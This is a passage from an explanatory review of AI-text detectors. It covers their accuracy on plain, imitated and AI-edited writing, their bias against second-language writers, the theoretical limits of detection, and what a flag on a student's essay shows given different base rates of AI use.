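The detectors caught nearly all of the plain AI text. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 study, found similar results, with Pangram and GPTZero both detecting all 200 texts written by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. AI text that imitated a person's writing evaded detection much more often, and a student could produce it without special software by pasting in a few old essays. In Epoch's test, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, though 33 is a small sample. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because AI had written the whole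 passage. If mixed verdicts count as detections, as they might for a lecturer who would investigate them, the miss rate on all imitations falls from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero.

Pangram's zero false positives on 495 passages are good evidence that its false-positive rate is low for established writers, but the passages come from only 99 people, and none were student work. Do cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives. This is reassuring, although a detector that wrongly flags 2% of assignments would still have about a 4% chance of flagging none of the 160.

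Other tests of commercial tools have been less favourable. The University of Florida (2026) describes a study in which Patrick Traynor and colleagues took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT's release, had language models write clones of them, and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors. Only two detectors performed well, and trivial changes to the AI text made even those much less reliable. Traynor concluded that the tools are not robust enough to decide cases that affect people's careers (FICS, 2026).

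*Trusting AI to detect AI?* (*Computers and Education*, March 2026) is the largest recent test of detectors on student work. It evaluated 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of authentic coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. They were also biased against science and engineering subjects, which the paper attributes to technical writing being formulaic. It concludes that existing detectors are inadequate for high-stakes assessment.

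That conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-perfect scores above, because detectors differ and a combined result for 13 tools is weak evidence about the best of them. Jabarian and Imas also had no coursework or code in their corpus. For a lecturer with a 300-word engineering assignment, the study of student work is more relevant, even though Pangram did almost perfectly on novels.

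### Why results differ by tool and genre

A classifier learns whatever separates human from AI texts in its training data, and some of those differences won't exist elsewhere. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that many detectors relied on stylistic cues specific to one dataset. The models with the highest accuracy on familiar data overfitted most, while simpler linear models were more consistent on new data. A developer who reports only the best result on familiar texts may therefore be promoting the detector that is least reliable on new ones.

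New AI models create a similar problem. Hao trained separate detectors on essays by different GPT models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, that answered two prompts from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American graduate admissions test. Each detector did very well on essays from the model it had trained on. Those results don't show how well a detector would do on a newer model, so developers have to keep retraining their detectors as new models are released.

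The updates also mean that a detector's accuracy can change under the same brand name. In the 2025 study, Originality.ai rarely flagged human writing but missed a lot of AI text. In Epoch's test a year later, it caught nearly all the plain AI text and flagged 4% of the human passages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second. Like Epoch, it found that Originality.ai detected more AI text but also wrongly flagged more human text. Originality.ai may have changed its product, or the difference may come from the texts tested. A university that chose it for its low false positive rate in the 2025 study could have ended up with more false positives than it expected.

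Genre affects both false positives and missed AI text, and can push them in opposite directions. In Epoch's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, but it also missed the fewest imitations in fiction. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) compared detectors on 32,000 texts, divided equally among scientific papers, creative writing, news and Yelp reviews. The ranking of the detectors changed substantially between genres, and it also changed with the measure of accuracy.

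The assignment can make detection harder. Garland compares a 500-word summary of an article with an essay about how a theory relates to the student's own life. Students and chatbots are likely to write much the same summary, whereas personal essays vary more from student to student, and most are less like what a chatbot would write. So a detector might be adequate for one assignment in a course and unfit for the next. The problem is probably especially severe for code, since a short exercise may have only a few sensible solutions.

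### The limit on any detector

Some texts could have come from either a person or an AI system, and no software can tell the source of such a text from its words alone. The mathematical measure of how far apart the two sources are is the total variation distance, TV. Consider any set of possible texts, and compare the chance that an AI text falls in it with the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest gap that any such set can produce. It equals

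TV = ½ × Σ |P_AI(x) − P_human(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text x. This is the same 0-to-1 distance that Garland's bound on false positives uses.

As an illustration, suppose that essays come in only three kinds.

| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Plain | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Quirky | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

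The differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40, so TV is 0.4. A detector that flags every smooth essay catches 60% of AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of exactly 40 points. No other rule can achieve a larger gap, because a detector is just a way of choosing which texts to flag, and TV is by definition the largest gap that any choice can produce. This holds at every threshold, which gives the general limit:

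true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that the detector catches. If a university insists on a false positive rate of 1% in this example, the upper limit on the true positive rate is 41%, but the best possible detector would catch only 3% of AI essays. Smooth essays are three times as common in the AI group, so the best available strategy is to flag one smooth essay in twenty at random. At low false positive rates, even the best possible detector may be far below the limit.

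*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this limit to AI text and predicted that detection would get harder. Its estimates of TV shrank as language models became more advanced. If TV reached 0, a detector would do no better than chance.

Detectors have done much better on recent chatbots than this suggests. The same inequality means that TV must be at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Pangram caught all of Epoch's plain AI passages and flagged none of the human ones, so TV must be close to 1 for 500-word passages of that kind. A likely reason is that companies train chatbots to do more than reproduce human writing. They first train a "base model" to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant, which gives it a recognisable style. *Humanized but Still True?* cites work showing that text from base models looks human to commercial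 detectors. Chatbots may therefore be easy to detect because of training choices that companies could reverse, and Epoch's imitation test shows that users can partly undo the effect of those choices with a prompt.

**Many kinds of human writer.** In March 2026 Garland argued that the standard formula leaves out a second difficulty, which would remain even if AI models stopped improving. The formula treats human writing as one source with known habits. But a university's thousands of students all write differently, and a lecturer who receives one essay usually doesn't know how its author normally writes. If the university wants to protect every student, the relevant distance is between AI text and the writing of the student who writes most like it. If that distance is 0.05 and no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, even the best detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

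Limiting the rate of false accusations only on average across students allows a detector to catch more AI text, but students who write most like a chatbot are falsely accused more often. In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within 0.05 of AI text, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. Those students would receive at least 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays written by the whole student body.

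Garland presents these figures as illustrations, and the recent accuracy results suggest that they are too pessimistic for at least some populations. If a tenth of Epoch's human passages had come from writers within 0.05 of AI text, Pangram could have caught all the plain AI text, as it did, only by flagging about 47 of the 495 human passages. It flagged none. But professional authors are probably further from a chatbot's style than first-year students are. A low average false positive rate also doesn't rule out a high rate for some individuals. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the detector flags one in a thousand of everyone's essays, or that it flags every essay by one student in a thousand.

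**Longer texts.** The main reply to these limits is that a detector can look at more evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if human and AI text differ at all, the distance between collections of independent samples approaches 1, its maximum, as the collections grow. If the distance for one sample is 0.1, even the best detector would rank a random AI sample above a random human one only about 60% of the time, but with enough samples it would almost always succeed. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number needed.

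Their natural example is a social media account with many posts. The sentences in an essay depend on one another, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent samples. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of the field, reports a theoretical argument that around 500 words should be enough even when the distance is very small. Schnell is more cautious, noting that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse but needn't bring the error close to zero. Garland adds that a university judging a single document gets no useful guarantee from the result on many samples. But length probably does help with Garland's problem, because a student whose paragraph could pass for a chatbot's may be much easier to recognise over ten pages.

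Detectors are less accurate on short text. In Jabarian and Imas's study, with thresholds tuned for each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, but only 0.5% of novel excerpts and no résumés, both of which averaged 800 to 1,000 words. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts* (2025) tested five detection methods on student essays and found that performance fell sharply when the researchers shortened the text or allowed few false positives. Both conditions apply to a university that checks 200-word answers and wants to avoid false accusations.

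Length can also mislead a detector. The 2024 review notes that ChatGPT tended to write longer answers than people did to the same prompts. If developers don't correct for this in the training data, the detector learns to treat length as a sign of AI and flags longer human texts.

### Second-language writing

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The 18 flagged by all seven had low perplexity, as one would expect from writers with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average flag rate fell to 12%.

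That was a fair test of what universities could buy or download at the time, and it explains why so many people distrust detectors, but it is poor evidence about the detectors of 2026. Even early methods could avoid the bias. Schnell contrasts Liang's study with one by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for GRE essays, reported near-perfect accuracy and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. A detector trained on many essays by second-language writers can learn that plain vocabulary is normal among them.

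A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026), tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 documents from a company that edits English for non-native writers. Most were academic papers and application essays. The researchers ran the detectors on both the author's original and the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Company policy let editors use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. About three quarters of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as the period before ChatGPT, so any flag on them was almost certainly a false positive. The false positive rates on these older documents ranged from 0% to 100%, as this selection shows.

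| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Likelihood-based | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Likelihood comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |

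The two versions have the same author and the same content, so differences between the last two columns come from style. Human editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a document and MAGE less likely. For both, the change in score tended to be larger where the editor had changed more. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 tools. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes the wording more predictable, which raises scores on methods based on predictability, while trained classifiers respond to other patterns. Whatever the cause, writing more like a native speaker would make some of these tools more likely to falsely flag a person's work.

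The false positive rates need careful reading because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them. A detector that flags 100% of documents may simply have the wrong threshold. One that flags 0% might be very accurate, or it might flag almost nothing, including AI text, and the study contained no AI-written texts to test which. In a 2025 test, for example, Binoculars flagged no human articles at the stricter of two thresholds but caught only 10% of articles by o1-pro.

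Park and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas did, as did Epoch AI, but neither reported separate results for second-language writers. In a 2026 evaluation for institutions that teach English as a foreign language, cited by Garland, Hadra and colleagues judged current tools "unsuitable as authoritative arbiters of authorship". So some newer methods flag hardly any second-language writing, contrary to what the 2023 results would suggest, but there is much less evidence about the commercial products that universities buy. A university could gather its own evidence by running its detector on essays that second-language students wrote before November 2022. It would have to test each kind of assignment separately and use enough essays to detect a false positive rate of 1% or 2%.

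### People as judges

Many lecturers believe they can recognise AI writing without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that some people can. They hired native English speakers through a freelancing site to judge 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half to match their titles and lengths.

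Four of the judges either didn't use chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 57% of the AI ones but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five other judges often used chatbots for writing and editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged only 3% of the human ones, with no training or feedback. By majority vote, these five got 299 of the 300 articles right, mistaking one AI article for human writing. Pangram was the only automatic detector that came close, catching 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones.

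The experienced judges looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also looked for signs of a human author. For example, journalists keep repeating "says", while chatbots switch to "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced judges often took any fancy word as a sign of AI, or took correct grammar as a sign of a person, although people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do. Human judges can give reasons like these for a verdict, and a student can dispute those reasons much more easily than a detector's score.

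Much of the accuracy came from combining the votes of the five experienced judges. One judge wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch, and another caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro because they relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Russell and colleagues found their first good judge by chance and then recruited four more with similar habits, who all did well, so experience with chatbots probably helps. But five people are too few to show how accurate experienced users are in general, and these five judged only journalism, with the AI articles written by 2024 models.

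Each judge earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article, while Pangram cost an average of about two cents per passage in Jabarian and Imas's study. A university could afford a panel for the few essays already in dispute, but not for everything its students hand in. Most suspicions begin with one lecturer reading alone, who, judging by the inexperienced group, will feel fairly sure whether or not they use chatbots.

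## What detectors do with human writing that AI has edited

The error rates so far come from texts that a person or an AI system wrote alone. Whether it is a mistake to flag an essay like Ana's, which a chatbot only corrected, depends on which rule applies, so anyone who measures a detector's errors on such texts first has to choose a rule.

In August 2026 Karr and colleagues reported that they had an AI model rewrite 336 recent research abstracts and that Pangram flagged 80% of the results. Pangram was right about that 80% if the rewrites count as AI text, and wrong if they count as human work that AI has polished. Karr and colleagues set out both readings and warn against calling the 80% a false positive rate, a term they keep for unmodified human writing. Where a rule permits the editing, the 80% is an assisted flag rate.

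### How light is a light edit?

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ran the first systematic test of how detectors respond to different amounts of AI editing. They started with 300 texts that people wrote before chatbots were widely used, 50 each of blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five language models then polished each text using 11 prompts. Four prompts specified a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified the share of words to change, from 1% to 75%. Saha and Feizi discarded the versions whose meaning had changed too much and ran the remaining 14,700 or so through 12 detectors.

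After minimal polishing by GPT-4o, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts, depending on the tool. GLTR, an early free detector, flagged 7% of the originals, 27% of the texts after a prompt to change 1% of the words, and 41% after a prompt for extremely minor polishing. When Llama 2, a small older model, did the extremely minor polishing, the commercial tools also produced high rates, with ZeroGPT flagging 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

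Many of the detectors also flagged texts at nearly the same rate however much the AI had changed. One RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% whether the prompt asked the AI to change 1% of the words or 75%.

The figures for the commercial detectors are probably higher than most users would have seen, because the thresholds were very low. Saha and Feizi set each threshold at the point that best separated 300 human texts from 300 AI texts, which was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on scales from 0 to 1. That choice was defensible, since Pangram still flagged none of the unedited texts, but few lecturers would act on a score of 0.02.

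The label "extremely minor" also refers to the edit requested, and the actual edit could be larger. In one blog post, GPT-4o did little more than add commas and capital letters and change "3:00am" to "3:00 AM". Llama 2 followed the instruction much less closely. About a third of its extremely minor versions are missing from the final dataset, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so the remaining ones may also have been edited more heavily than the label suggests.

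The same problem affects *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025), which reports one of the worst failures of a commercial detector. The study had ten models polish 400 human-written articles from 2020 or earlier, and tested Originality.ai on 100 of the articles. The detector classified 92% of the originals as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them with instructions to change 10% of the text.

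The researchers also measured how much each model changed the text. In the table, word overlap is the number of distinct words the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Model asked to change 10% | Word overlap with the original | Polished articles judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% |
| Mistral | 65% | 12% |
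| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 45% | 12% |

Changing one word in ten gives an overlap of about 82%. Gemma 3's overlap of 45% means that it replaced nearly four words in ten, and Mistral replaced about two in ten. Of these five models, only Claude kept to the limit, and its edits barely changed the verdicts. So the fall from 92% to 12% mostly shows the effect of fairly heavy editing.

The amount of editing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3 changed slightly more text than GPT-4o did, yet Originality.ai judged most of Llama 3's versions human. The detector may be better at recognizing some models' Arabic than others'. The exact figures also warrant caution, because Almohaimeed and colleagues report identical Originality.ai results at the 10% and 25% settings for all ten models, although most of the models changed noticeably more text at 25%.

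Two of the commercial products that Saha and Feizi tested have since changed. The version of Pangram they tested was a binary detector that gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Version 3.0, from December 2025, estimates how much AI editing a text contains. GPTZero now sorts texts into human, mixed and AI. The flag rates of 43% and 65% therefore come from older tools, and newer studies give a better idea of what Ana would face today.

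### Rewritten abstracts

Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash make three new versions of each: a rewrite using only the abstract, a rewrite using the full article as well, and a new abstract written from the article alone. They counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then ran all the texts through commercial software that disguises AI writing and tested them again.

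| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract only | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| Rewritten with the article to consult | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| Written fresh from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| All AI versions after evasion software | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

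The older abstracts give the clearest evidence because neither detector flagged any of the originals, so the AI rewriting must have caused the flags on the new versions. Pangram was very good at detecting AI involvement. Given a random original and a random abstract-only rewrite from this period, it scored the rewrite higher about 98% of the time. It was much worse at telling a rewritten abstract from one that AI had composed, which is the difference between Ana and Ben. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. For the recent abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of flagged rewrites from 85% to 80%.

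The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors had used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and suspect that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But neither detector flagged any theology or political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Unless theologians' style has changed much since then, AI use probably explains much of the difference.

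These results support a narrower conclusion than Karr and colleagues' claim that detectors punish acceptable editing. They asked the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, without limiting it to grammar. Many universities that allow proofreading would not allow a full rewrite. The texts were researchers' published abstracts, not student essays, and only one AI model rewrote them. Ana asked for corrected grammar and smoother phrasing, so her risk of being flagged may be well below 64%.

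Karr and colleagues also conclude that honest AI editing carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with evasion software. For these detectors and texts, that accurately describes who gets flagged. However, the software worked just as well on the polished abstracts, reducing their flag rate to between 3% and 4%. Honest writers are at a disadvantage because they have no reason to buy it. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts still reported the science correctly, so an ordinary reader might have noticed errors in some of them.

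### Three labels instead of two

A test on peer reviews found a far lower flag rate for polished text. Saha and colleagues, a different team from Saha and Feizi, had several AI models polish reviews that researchers had written for computer science conferences in 2017 or earlier. The prompts told the models to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the structure, meaning and technical content. Saha's team discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero then labelled the polished reviews as follows.

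| Detector | AI | Mixed | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 3.4% | 86.1% | 10.5% |

If a conference penalises only the label "AI", it will wrongly accuse about 3% of reviewers who polished within the rules, whichever detector it uses. If it also penalises "mixed", Pangram flags 25% of the polished reviews and GPTZero flags 90%. Having "mixed" as a third label helps only if the institution has decided what to do about it.

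The gap between 3% here and 64% to 80% in the study of abstracts probably comes mainly from the instructions to the AI, although the texts, the models and the definition of a flag also differed. Saha and colleagues tested instructions directly. When they gave the model the paper under review, left out the request to preserve content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft, the model often added technical points the reviewer had not made. Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews polished in this looser way as AI. A reviewer could cause such additions by accident and might not notice them without comparing the polished review with the draft.

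When the researchers accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI. Machine translation was riskier. The researchers had no collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated English reviews into another language and back. Pangram labelled at least 1% of these as AI, and 4.5% with one pairing of translation tools. The risk also depended on the model used for polishing. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, compared with 5.5% of those polished by the open model Qwen 3, so two reviewers who follow the same rule can face very different risks of being flagged.

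The "mixed" label misses some work that combines human and AI contributions. In another condition, the AI expanded the main points of a human review to about four times their length. Saha and colleagues consider the results mixed because a person supplied the judgements, but Pangram labelled 93% of them AI and only 6% mixed. The researchers therefore doubt an estimate by Pangram Labs, the company behind the detector, that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Some of those reviewers may have formed their own opinions and had a chatbot write them up. That would still break a rule that allows only polishing, but it is a lesser offence than never having formed an opinion.

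Evasion software was also less effective on reviews than on abstracts. After fully AI-generated reviews went through it, Pangram still labelled 45% of them AI and 48% mixed, and GPTZero labelled 87% AI. GPTZero labelled 3% of polished human reviews AI before they went through the software and 66% afterwards, so a reviewer who had done nothing wrong but used it out of worry could have made a false accusation more likely. Evasion rates for one kind of text and one version of a detector may not hold for others.

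### Measuring the degree of editing

Pangram 3.0 is based on *EditLens*, a paper by Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Pangram Labs. They argue that it makes no sense to label AI-polished text as either human or AI. When a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, every word has a clear author, but when AI rephrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence and the words can't be divided between them. EditLens therefore estimates how much AI has changed the human original.

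To train EditLens, the researchers needed texts with known amounts of AI editing. They took human-written reviews, stories, web articles and news reports from before late 2022 and had three AI models edit them, using 303 different instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive. They then scored the distance between the original and edited versions on a scale from 0 to 1, using one of two methods. One converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how far apart the lists are. The other counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. EditLens learned to predict this score from the edited version alone, because a lecturer never has the original.

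The distance is useful only if it matches what people mean by "more edited". Three annotators with long experience of AI text looked at 100 originals, each with two edited versions, and chose the version that AI had edited more. Their agreement with the automatic measures was moderate, at 0.67 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even people who can see the original don't fully agree on how much AI has changed it.

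Cutting the scale at two points turns EditLens into a three-way classifier. It correctly labeled 90% of about 6,000 test texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. The table also gives each label an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of texts of that kind that the detector finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.

| Detector | Correct overall | F1, human | F1, AI-edited | F1, AI-generated |
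|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90% | 90 | 87 | 94 |
| GPTZero | 75% | 77 | 51 | 90 |
| Pangram before version 3.0 | 73% | 76 | 43 | 89 |

All three detectors were weakest on AI-edited text, but EditLens did far better on it than the others. EditLens had an advantage because the test texts came from the same process as its training texts. Its average F1 fell from 90 to 87 on emails, which it had not trained on, and to 85 on text from an unfamiliar AI model.

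The scores also tend to rise with heavier editing. Among nine standard Grammarly commands, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When AI edited the same human text five times in a row, the average score rose at each step. It isn't obvious what EditLens picks up on, since editing leaves a fainter pattern than composition. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared texts on 14 measures of style, but these didn't capture how often AI editors use certain linking words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as common, though a careful student might well use both without help.

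A single score can't show where AI edited a text. MixDetect, the word-level detector that Bao and colleagues published in September 2026, measures separately how many words AI edited and how strongly it edited them. Among the Grammarly commands, asking for more detail mainly raised the share of edited words, while paraphrasing had a relatively large effect on the strength of the edits. As a three-way classifier, MixDetect had an average F1 of 92 on the EditLens test texts and 87 on the emails. A smaller public version of EditLens scored 88 and 67 on the same tests.

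For people like Ana, the most useful finding about MixDetect is that it responds to something specific to AI editing and not to revision in general, at least in the collection Bao and colleagues tested. They used 86 sets of argumentative texts, each with a first draft, the writer's own revision and an AI-edited version. The average MixDetect score was 0.011 for both human versions and 0.594 for the AI-edited version, which scored highest in every set. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that ordinary copy-editing by professionals shifted the scores of several free detectors.

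Its estimates for individual words are much less reliable. Among words that AI had replaced, the predicted strength of the edit correlated at only 0.38 with the measured strength, where 1 would be a perfect match. A lecturer shouldn't treat a highlight as fact when asking a student to explain the phrase. MixDetect and EditLens rank different versions of the same text in the same order at least 98% of the time, but this is weak confirmation of either, since MixDetect learned from the EditLens training texts. Bao and colleagues say decisions about misconduct should not rest on their method alone.

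### Turnitin's percentage

Many lecturers see Turnitin's AI score, which is the percentage of a submission that the software attributes to AI. In principle, this works when a student mixes their own passages with AI-generated ones. If a student writes six paragraphs and pastes in three from a chatbot, about a third of the essay is AI-generated. But when a student writes an essay and AI then polishes all of it, there is no correct percentage.

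A detector's estimate of how much of a text is AI-generated can be well off even when the text is a patchwork of human and AI passages. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University and founder of an AI company, put 81 sample essays through Turnitin, ranging from wholly human to wholly AI-generated. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. But its estimate was often too high when AI had produced between 15% and 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had produced 70% or more.

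Turnitin does not report scores below 20%. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that the company accepts missing some AI text to limit unfounded accusations. The cutoff protects students whose essays contain a few machine-like sentences, but it also prevents lecturers from distinguishing an essay with no AI text from one with a little. Even with this cutoff, an essay with 15% AI text could score 20% or more if Turnitin overestimates the amount.

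Atamhenwan concludes that students who use AI openly and within the rules have "nothing to fear". The results don't quite support this, since the overestimates were for the essays with the least AI text. Johnston replied that scores rose with the amount of AI writing, and that a small set of artificially mixed essays may not represent real submissions. The study also measured shares of AI-generated words, so it doesn't show how Turnitin would score an essay that AI had lightly corrected throughout.

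### What a degree of editing can settle

A reliable measure of editing would be enough to enforce a quantity rule. A lecturer who accepts proofreading but not wholesale rewriting could set a cut-off between the two, as Thai and colleagues suggest. When used only to separate fully AI-generated text from everything else, EditLens was 96% accurate. Ana would fare much better under the lecturer's cut-off than she does with a binary detector. But she couldn't know in advance which side her essay would fall on, because the rule would depend on how far the essay had moved from her draft, which only the software estimates.

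A middling score could come from a human draft edited by AI or an AI draft edited by a human, and most institutions also want to know which. Thai and colleagues found that one round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell by 0.33 on average, and it fell in 89% of cases. A student who spends an evening revising a chatbot's essay could therefore end up with a similar score to a classmate who wrote every paragraph and then asked AI for a thorough rephrasing.

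Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, try to identify who wrote the draft. A language model estimates the probability of each word or word fragment twice, once using all the preceding text and once using only the fragment just before it. They measure how much the additional text improves the model's prediction and compare that with the improvement expected at that point based on the model's probabilities. They then add up the differences to score the whole passage.

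Tang and colleagues tested the method on a collection that includes human drafts edited by AI and AI drafts that a person or program had revised to sound more human. Across all texts, edited and unedited, a passage that began as an AI draft scored higher than one that began as a human draft 89% of the time. The same scores were much worse at identifying who had produced the final wording, at 66%, so draft origin and final wording leave partly separate traces. Amazon KDP's definition of AI-generated books depends on who wrote the draft, so this method is closer to what Amazon would need than any measure of editing. But among edited texts alone, the 89% figure for draft origin fell to 77%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human drafts across the whole collection, the method caught 62% of AI drafts.

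None of these scores shows who had the ideas, and a low score doesn't mean the editing was harmless. In a course that grades grammar, for example, a student who only asks AI to "Fix any mistakes" is still having it do graded work.

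## What a flag proves when most honest work uses AI

A lecturer looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that the student broke a rule. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged essays whose writers broke a rule. It depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is how common rule-breaking is among all the essays checked. The detector's error rates alone don't give this probability, because they are measured on essays whose origin is already known.

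### When AI use is rare

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) made the best-known argument from false positives: at Turnitin's reported rate of 1%, 75,000 human-written papers would produce about 750 false flags. The sum doesn't show what share of all flags would be false, because that also depends on the number of correct ones. Suppose that AI had written 1% of the 75,000 papers and the detector caught 90% of those. It would have produced 675 correct flags and about 742 false ones, so a flag would have been wrong slightly more often than right. If AI had written 20% of the papers, there would have been 13,500 correct flags and 600 false ones, and a flag would have been right 96% of the time. In general, if p is the base rate of AI-written text, t the share of it that the detector catches and a the false positive rate, then

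positive predictive value = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half are AI-generated, it flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. In *The Paradox of the False Positive*, Bruff describes the extreme case, where a lecturer has 300 assignments and none of the students used AI. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about three of them, all wrongly.

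Early detectors were much worse than these examples assume. Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, calculated how often a flag from OpenAI's own detector would be right. The detector flagged 26% of AI text and 9% of human text. If AI had written 5% of homework, about 13% of flags would have been right. For 80% of flags to be right, AI would have had to write at least 58% of homework.

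### When AI use is common

The base rate of AI writing in student work has risen a great deal since 2023. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written by its detector's estimate, up from an average of 3% when it launched its first detector in April 2023. By July 2026 the figure for American institutions was 19.4%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). Half of all the student work Turnitin assessed showed some evidence of AI writing.

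The share of all submissions that are falsely flagged can't exceed the false positive rate. If Turnitin's 1% rate applies to these high scores, up to a third of them could have been false in 2023, but at most one in fifteen since October 2025. So a flag is much better evidence of AI involvement when AI use is widespread.

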